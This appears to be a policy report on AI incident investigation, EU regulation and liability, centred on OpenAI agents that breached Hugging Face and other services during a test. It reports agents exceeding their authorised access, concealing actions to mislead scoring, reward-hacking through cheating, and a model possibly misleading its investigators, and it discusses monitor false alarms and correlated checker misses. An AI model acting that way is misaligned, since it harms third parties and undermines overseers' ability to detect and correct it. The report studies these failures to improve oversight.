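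The Commission's requests to more than 30 companies were its first regulatory move under the AI Act, according to the news service MLex (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the AI Office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk notes that the November questions also cover reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

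### What the published accounts settle

OpenAI's account addresses most of the five questions, but the outside investigators examined only some of its answers.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The outside inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A timeline from May to July | The agents' actions, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
| Why? | Unsolved test tasks, faults in training, missing safeguards and poor escalation | The agents' reasoning and the design of the test |
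| Whom did it affect? | Hugging Face, OpenAI's research systems and some accounts on other services | Outside its scope |
| What must change? | Security, monitoring, training and incident response | Outside its scope |
| Who checks the change? | OpenAI briefs its own Safety and Security Committee | Outside its scope |

The strongest evidence about causes concerns the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. This supports OpenAI's view that agents stuck on very hard tasks drove much of the activity, but it does not explain why they attacked another company instead of giving up. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may be part of the reason, but nobody outside the company has published a check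 of that finding.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses in its public products. In a later experiment, it found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. This suggests that a management decision contributed to the incident, as well as a fault in the model. A company may have to remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do, but it can still monitor the test.

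On 28 July, after its first disclosure, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it would notify the services' owners directly. The owner of a small service might not notice such an intrusion, so an investigation that relies on victims coming forward could miss some of them.

### Six days at OpenAI

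The outside team consisted of two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's technical report is 37.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of METR's investigation. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the final week. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh question, whether the test had contributed to the models' behaviour. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access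 to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

The original plan allowed only two days. The team first worked from about 285 records of agents' runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back and provided a broader set of records, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its records included the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The benefits agency's evaluator could similarly choose refusal letters at random and check that each appears in the supplier's logs.

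OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators could not run new tests on it. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. With more time, investigators could have had another company's model repeat the work and compared the results.

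OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. One of these redactions concerns how the main model was trained and used. A critic on LessWrong's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objects that OpenAI had broad editorial control and could refuse future access. The critic argues that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense".

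METR stands by its conclusions but partly concedes the point about future access. It says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced its decisions on drafting, editing and redaction.

The critic goes too far, because METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and could have used its redaction statement to warn readers of a serious omission. The investigation's limited scope is a bigger problem than the redactions. An assurance that the answers omit nothing important does not cover questions that nobody was allowed to investigate, such as how well OpenAI had handled the warning in May.

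Shortly before the inquiry began, METR asked AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations, or at least review them. Investigators would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. The Hugging Face inquiry examined the agents' reasoning but not its origins in training, so it was not a full root-cause investigation by METR's standard.

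### What an accident board could add

Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that aviation developed independent accident investigation for test flights as well as ordinary ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, is separate from the airlines, the manufacturers and the aviation regulator, and it can compel companies to provide records and testimony. Manufacturers contribute their engineers' knowledge, but the board decides what to investigate and publishes its own findings. It aims to prevent further accidents and leaves liability to the courts.

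The board needs to be separate from the regulator because the regulator may have contributed to the accident, for instance by approving a faulty design. An AI authority could likewise have overlooked a warning or written an unclear rule. The board recommends changes, and the regulator decides whether to require them.

A board with these powers could have investigated OpenAI's handling of the May warning without the company's consent and demanded supervised access to the deactivated model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. GovAI, a research organisation, wants independent investigations to be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require such investigations. The paper recommends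 that the law specify which data developers must preserve, since a board's powers are of little use if the records are gone.

One objection to an AI investigation board is that it would be too slow. METR and Redwood published their findings about six weeks after the attack ended, while a major air accident investigation often takes a year or more. By then, an AI company may have replaced the model several times. Aviation investigators partly solve this problem by issuing a preliminary report, normally within 30 days, and urgent recommendations when they find a continuing danger. An AI board could do the same.

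Companies might also become less open if every admission could trigger an investigation. But Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose more face more scrutiny. Compulsory investigations would reduce that disadvantage. GovAI suggests trying legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

The benefits agency can arrange a smaller version through its contract. After a serious incident, a public audit office could choose the investigator, as it could for an evaluation, and set the questions. The supplier could correct factual errors in the report but not narrow its scope.

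### Whether OpenAI had to report the incident

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers and policy experts disagree about whether the AI Act required it to. Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable, while Küsters thinks it probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules.

Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was unreleased.

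However, METR found that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another company's live systems are arguably no longer in a laboratory test. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

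It is also disputed whether the attack caused the kind of harm that counts as a serious incident under the Act. Fischer and Presta note that it caused no death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. They say it arguably did not meet the Act's other tests for a serious incident either. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

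The case for a duty to report is fairly strong here because a released model took part and the agents compromised another company's systems. It would have been weaker if only unreleased models had been involved, or if the agents had escaped their test environment without harming anyone.

US state laws were no clearer. Officials in California said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. The reporting trigger closest to the incident covers models that deceive their developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to conceal anything. METR and Redwood later found that some had, mainly to mislead the test's scoring system. Arnold and Llerena object to laws that make reporting depend on facts that only a report or investigation can reveal.

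### OpenAI's promised changes

OpenAI says it is isolating its tests more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) also promises to centralise its response to incidents. Clearer rules, the most direct answer to the failure in May, will state when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

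OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Küsters warns that recognising a dangerous run afterwards is much easier than picking it out from millions of others at the time. Suppose a company monitors 1 million runs, of which 100 are dangerous. If the monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff receive 95 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, the false alerts would take nearly 1,700 hours to dismiss, and tired staff might dismiss some real ones too. To support its claim, OpenAI would need to publish the monitors' false-alarm rate and their results on incidents their designers had not already studied.

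Outsiders can more easily check how soon OpenAI notifies the people affected, and its record so far is mixed. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare programme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI also filed an EU report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

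The internal changes are harder to verify. The AI Office can demand documents about them and can impose fines. Documents can show that a 30-minute rule exists, but not that staff follow it. With OpenAI's agreement, an outside auditor could test this by planting a harmless action that should trigger a severe alert, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long they take to pause the run.

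## Deciding who pays for harm

Liability law can compensate people harmed by an incident, which even a thorough investigation does not do. It can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for its failures has a reason to spend money on safeguards. That reason is weak if few injured people can prove their case.

### Three grounds for a claim

The details differ between countries, but most claims rest on one of three grounds.

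| Ground | What the injured person must prove | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care and so caused the harm. | The agency launched the system without tests that a careful agency would have run. |
| Product liability without fault | The product was defective, and the defect caused a kind of harm that the law covers. | The software was defective, however careful its supplier was. |
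| Contract | The defendant broke a binding promise, which caused a loss. | The supplier promised an error rate of 1% and delivered 3%. |

A supplier that tested its software thoroughly has a good defence against a negligence claim. Under strict product liability, which does not require fault, it may still have to pay for a defect that its tests missed.

Contract law mainly helps the agency, which can sue its supplier. The claimant has no contract with the supplier, and a right to benefits usually comes from legislation rather than a contract. Many countries also have special rules for claims against public bodies.

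### Why AI makes proof difficult

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alarm fails to sound and a patient dies. The family can prove that there was no alert, but the reason may lie in millions of learned numbers that nobody can read like ordinary program code. If the system's output is partly random, running the same case again may even trigger the alarm.

The family may also not know whom to sue. One firm might have trained the model and another built the alarm around it, while the hospital chose the alert threshold, and each can blame the others. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about how hard it is to assign responsibility along such a chain.

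The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time the case reaches court. The family then depends on logs and saved model versions, which the defendant usually holds.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes some of these claims easier. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but an update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new rules.

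Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. An AI provider counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. A deployer can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original maker's control and then putting it into service. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

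The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The directive helps in several ways, which the family of the sepsis patient could use:

- **Disclosure.** If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as the alarm's test results and logs. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.
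- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the supplier fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A system without the logging that the law requires would break such a rule.
- **Presumed cause.** Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the death if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm.
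- **Excessive difficulty.** If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only needs to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. They do not have to explain how the model works.

The supplier can rebut each presumption. It might show, for example, that the patient would have died even if the alarm had sounded.

An alarm's failure to give a warning is itself relevant to whether the product is defective, but one missed patient would not prove a defect, since no alarm catches every case. A court would ask what level of safety the public is entitled to expect.

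The rules on updates matter for systems that get worse in use. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if it can still update the software and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. If the alarm's calibration worsened after launch, as it did in Kopanitsa's hospitals, good results at launch would not be enough to protect the supplier.

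A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Suppliers of AI systems are likely to rely on this defence for failures that escape testing, but it fails if anyone could have discovered the defect with that knowledge, even if the supplier itself lacked it. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

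If several companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost. They cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the family.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Many other harms that AI causes, such as lost money, privacy breaches and discrimination, do not by themselves create liability under it. The benefits agency's wrong refusals therefore generally fall outside the directive, as would an agent's deletion of a business database. Someone whose address the agency revealed could still seek compensation under the GDPR.

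Countries also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so people in Austria may have to rely on the older rules for longer.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have helped people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Fault-based claims can cover financial loss or discrimination where national law allows, so the proposal could have helped some of the people the Product Liability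 Directive leaves out.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed US criticism of European regulation, but that the proposal already had little chance of passing. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the decision official on 6 October 2025.

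*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for a new AI liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development as well, which would include incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so it cannot replace a liability law.

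### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. McGee pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

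The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out evidence against both the driver, McGee, and the manufacturer, Tesla. McGee admitted that it was the driver's job to watch the road. During McGee's three months of ownership, the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla had records of this misuse but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of the system.

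The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. According to its manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where the crash happened.

The judge dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but the claims of defective design and failure to warn went to trial. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the judge reasoned that the carelessness of the driver, McGee, did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

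In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who was not a defendant, 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted criticisms of the design, namely that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and that its checks on drivers' attention were inadequate. It also mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

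The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reports. Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The victims waited more than six years for the verdict, and a higher court could still overturn it.

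### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's case was much smaller and quicker. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

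In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. A screenshot proved what the airline's chatbot had said. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada could not show that it had taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate.

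Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The airline's defence based on its contract terms also failed because it did not provide a copy of them.

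The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision and does not bind courts.

### Dividing the blame

In the Tesla case, the maker bore a third of the responsibility and the driver bore the rest. In Moffatt, the deployer bore full responsibility, and the chatbot's developer was not a party to the case.

The difference is partly due to what each user knew and could control. McGee had received warnings and could have braked, while Moffatt had no practical reason to doubt the chatbot. Someone the benefits agency wrongly refuses has even less control than Moffatt. A caseworker who confirms a refusal without reading the file is more like McGee, but works for the agency, so the agency would usually have to pay.

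Who pays also depends on the governing law. If a court had applied the EU's new directive to the Florida crash and found the car defective, the victims could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla, because a third party's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from that person. Under the directive, courts also consider foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration, and a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe simply by adding warnings.

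### When most victims never recover their losses

Suppose the benefits agency sends out all 300 of its weekly wrong refusals, and each costs the claimant €1,000. The total loss is €300,000 a week. If claimants recover only 5% of it, the agency pays €15,000 and they bear the other €285,000. If the €1,000 is the unpaid benefit itself, the agency keeps that €285,000 in its budget.

Now suppose that a better review process would cost €50,000 a week and prevent half of the wrong refusals. It would save claimants €150,000, so it is clearly worth having. But it would reduce the agency's compensation payments by only €7,500. In general, a safeguard pays for itself through lower compensation only if

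share of losses recovered × losses prevented > cost of the safeguard

Here victims would have to recover more than a third of their losses. Different rules could change the result:

| Rule | Agency pays each week without the safeguard | Safeguard saves the agency | Worth €50,000 to the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims recover 5% | €15,000 | €7,500 | No |
| Strict liability raises this to 15% | €45,000 | €22,500 | No |
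| A group claim raises it to 60% | €180,000 | €90,000 | Yes |
| Victims recover 5%, and the agency pays a €500 fine per wrong refusal | €165,000 | €82,500 | Yes |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why strict liability may not be enough. Under strict liability, people don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to find out that the refusal was wrong and sue.

A group claim lets one case cover many people, including some who would not have sued alone. It works best for systematic errors, where everyone's claim depends on the same fault. Courts may still refuse to combine the cases. In October 2026, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported that a US appeals court had undone a class action accusing Tesla of misleading customers about its cars' self-driving abilities.

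A fine does not depend on victims coming forward, but the authority has to know how many errors there were. If the fine were the same for any number of errors, the agency would have little reason to cut them from 300 to 150. Taxpayers provide the money when an authority fines a public body, and the managers responsible may lose nothing. Article 99 of the AI Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies.

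The agency could instead compensate every affected person it finds when it searches its logs for similar errors, whether or not they complain. If the department that runs the system paid this compensation from its own budget, its managers would have a direct reason to pay for the better review.

### Contracts and insurance

Suppliers often use contracts to pass the risk of failure to their customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The new EU directive makes the seller of an agent liable for injuries but not for purely financial losses, so it would not stop suppliers from passing those losses to customers.

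A cap on liability has a similar effect. Suppose the agency's supplier limits its liability to one year's fee of €500,000. At a recovery rate of 5%, the agency pays victims €780,000 a year and can pass on at most €500,000, and only if it proves that the supplier broke the contract. If every victim recovered in full, the agency would owe €15.6 million and the supplier would still pay at most €500,000, about 3% of the total. The supplier would have little financial reason to correct the model, even though it may be the only one able to do so.

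The agency could negotiate a higher liability cap for discrimination and for faults that the supplier knew about but did not report. It could also require the supplier to pay for each wrong refusal above an agreed rate, as measured by a random review. A small supplier might be unable to pay large claims, so the agency should ask for proof of insurance.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 400 agencies, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million loss. It expects to pay €4 million a year, and more than ten claims in a year would be very rare. If all 400 use the same model and one fault affects them all, the average is still €4 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €400 million in a bad one, which could bankrupt it.

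This is one reason some insurers exclude AI losses from their policies. Another is that they have few past claims to base prices on. Other insurers offer cover but require controls, such as limits on what an agent can do, an independent evaluation or a tested backup. These controls can make losses smaller and easier to estimate. They do not remove the common fault, so an insurer may also limit how many customers using the same model it covers.

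An insurer's requirements can make a deployer more careful, but the insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, not on the total harm. If the benefits agency's victims recover €15,000 of every €300,000 in harm, the premium will reflect the €15,000.

### Does liability slow useful deployment?

Critics argue that large awards can keep beneficial products off the market. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla's appeal, warns that the punitive damages will discourage advances in car-safety technology that are making roads safer. It says Tesla followed industry standards, warned drivers and kept improving the system. A coalition that includes insurers also wants the court to reverse the verdict, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

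Liability can discourage manufacturers from offering safety features that prevent more harm than they cause. Suppose a braking feature prevents ten crashes for every one it causes. The manufacturer may have to pay for that one crash, but it receives nothing from most of the people who avoided the ten. If the payments exceed its profit, it may withdraw a feature that saves lives.

The other side argues that a company should pay for the harm its product causes, as it pays for steel or electricity. Otherwise injured people subsidise the product, and a careless manufacturer can undercut a careful one. Liability can also lead a company to improve a product instead of withdrawing it. Tesla, for example, could have kept Autopilot available on highways and blocked it on roads where its manual advised against using it.

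The foundation's brief is only about punitive damages, not compensation for victims. Its concern about the size of these damages is reasonable, since the jury's punitive award was almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation and unpredictable awards are hard to plan for. But its evidence that such awards hold back innovation is weak, and one of the works it cites on the subject is from 1989, decades before Autopilot.

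For benefit decisions, the greater danger is that the agency pays too little for the harm it causes. Even if liability made it pay twenty times as much, it would only be covering the losses from that harm.

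## Making the safeguards work together

Each safeguard needs information, staff or time from the others as well as funding. If the benefits agency's appeals office discovers a fault but never tells the people who set the system's permissions, the fault stays in place.

### What each safeguard needs from the others

Suppose the system again misreads four-weekly payslips as weekly ones. If an evaluation finds this fault, the agency knows which permission to withdraw. If the evaluator misses it, caseworkers' overrides and claimants' appeals can still reveal it, provided someone counts the reasons for them. A report from another agency with the same software could also expose it. Any of these signals should lead to a new test, and the result may change the permissions again.

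A manual fallback makes it practical to act on a bad result. Without one, managers will look for reasons to keep a faulty system running. Liability gives them a reason to pay for the other safeguards, and evaluation may offset part of the cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI companies could reduce their exposure to liability by having outsiders verify their safety practices.

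These links can fail even where reporting works. Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting incident data does not reduce risk by itself. For example, on 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had already collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft in recent years, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026).

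Before the crash, a plane near the airport came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abort its landing. That incident led to a working group, which recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA did neither until after the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. Some of the board's own 50 recommendations were still open six months after it adopted its final report, according to the July 2026 *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026).

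### An owner, a threshold and a deadline for each link

The agency can prevent this by writing a rule for each link between safeguards. Staff identify what one safeguard produces and which other safeguard depends on it. They name one person who must act on it, and a deputy, and set the threshold and deadline for acting. They should also specify what happens if the deadline passes, with the safer option as the default. For example, the system's permission to decide a group of claims could lapse automatically if nobody has reviewed a bad test result by Friday.

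| Link | Owner | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation to permissions | Head of claims | The system fails its pass mark for any group | Withdraw that group's claims from the system the same day |
| Overrides to fallback | Shift supervisor | Caseworkers reject 90 proposed refusals in a day | Start manual work within an hour |
| Appeals to investigation | Head of appeals | One successful appeal that suggests a repeated fault | Search the logs within two working days |
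| Incident report to re-test | Evaluation lead | A serious incident here or at another user of the system | Finish the test within five working days |
| Compensation to budget | Finance director | A safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs | Decide at the next monthly meeting |

Thresholds for common errors should normally be rates. Abraham, Chen and colleagues point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that a rising number of incidents may reflect greater use or more reporting, not greater risk. If successful appeals rise from 30 to 45 a week while claims rise from 10,000 to 15,000, the rate is unchanged. For a severe failure, such as sending someone's address to a stranger, the threshold should be a single case.

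The agency also shouldn't wait for a fault to appear in public databases. Reports of the self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied appeared an average of 170 days after the event.

Every extra step is another chance for the response to fail. If a repair depends on five steps in a row and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To reach 90% overall, each step would have to work about 98% of the time.

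### Layers that fail together

By contrast, when several safeguards check the same decision, a failure gets through only if all of them miss it. Suppose caseworkers, an automated checker and a random review each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of failures (0.1³ = 0.001).

Now suppose a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that disables all three. That shared cause lets 2% of failures through, and each safeguard misses another 8% for its own reasons:

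joint miss rate ≈ 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

About 2% of wrong refusals would get past all three safeguards, some twenty times the rate if the misses were independent. At 300 wrong refusals a week, that is roughly six a week rather than about one every three weeks.

Engineers call the shared fraction, here 0.2, the beta factor. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change the joint failure rate, because 0.02 + 0.08⁴ is still 2.0%. Halving the shared fraction would cut the rate to about 1.1%. The agency therefore gains more by separating its safeguards than by adding another of the same kind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme cases for ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. They would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they shared every weakness.

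Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 agent actions that a checker should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, although independent errors would have given 1.1%. By the formula above, it was as if nearly half of each model's misses had a shared cause. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the models, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. That model therefore worked better with the rules than with the other model, even though the rules missed more on their own, because the rules failed on mostly different cases.

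This test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checkers, and the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in one unfamiliar set of cases. Yang also could not tell how much of the overlap came from similarities between the models and how much from hard cases. More capable models may not solve the problem, because *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research across many pairs of models in which errors became more correlated as capability rose.

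At the benefits agency, the shared causes are mostly ordinary:

- **Supplier.** The same company's model proposes the refusals and checks them.
- **Test data.** The evaluator and the appeals office both rely on answers from caseworkers who misunderstood a benefit rule.
- **Logs.** Investigators, appeal reviewers and the staff who search for similar claims all need the same records.
- **Network.** One outage stops the AI system, the manual work and the appeals.
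- **Staff.** The same 60 people review refusals, hear appeals and run the fallback.

Overwork contributed to the Washington collision. One controller was handling both planes and helicopters, and an assistant was supposed to help spot conflicts. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the board's finding that combining the two jobs increased the controller's workload and harmed performance. It also increased the assistant's workload. About 90 seconds before the crash, the controller and assistant had 12 aircraft to handle. With a separate helicopter controller, they would have had seven. Enough staff were on duty to split the jobs.

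Staff can take the safeguards two at a time and ask what single event would stop both. Seven safeguards make 21 pairs, which a small group could discuss in a day. The agency could then store its logs on a separate network and reserve a few appeal reviewers whom managers are not allowed to reassign during an outage.

### Why liability discourages candour

Incident reporting and liability can work against each other. Suppose an engineer at the supplier writes in a report, "We knew in March that the model misread four-weekly payslips." That sentence would help an authority warn other agencies. It would also help the benefits agency prove that the supplier broke its contract, so the supplier's lawyers would have a reason to remove it.

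Suppose a candid report would add €400,000 to a supplier's expected legal costs, and a hidden fault has a 10% chance of being discovered. Hiding the fault is cheaper unless discovery would cost the supplier more than €4 million in total. The law can encourage candid reporting by increasing the penalty for concealment, making discovery more likely or reducing the legal costs that follow a candid report.

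*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries in the US and finds that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often need opposite designs. Learning depends on people volunteering their mistakes, which they will not do if the office they report to may fine them, but it is hard for an office to hold anyone to account without the power to impose penalties. The paper suggests that governments may need separate systems. Regulators can also be reluctant to ask for reports that would make them look bad.

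### How aviation protects people who report

The main model for confidential reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

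The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run it since 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days and can send urgent warnings to whoever can fix the hazard. Staff remove everything that identifies the reporter, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

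The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections. First, the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet all of these conditions:

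- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years;
- they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

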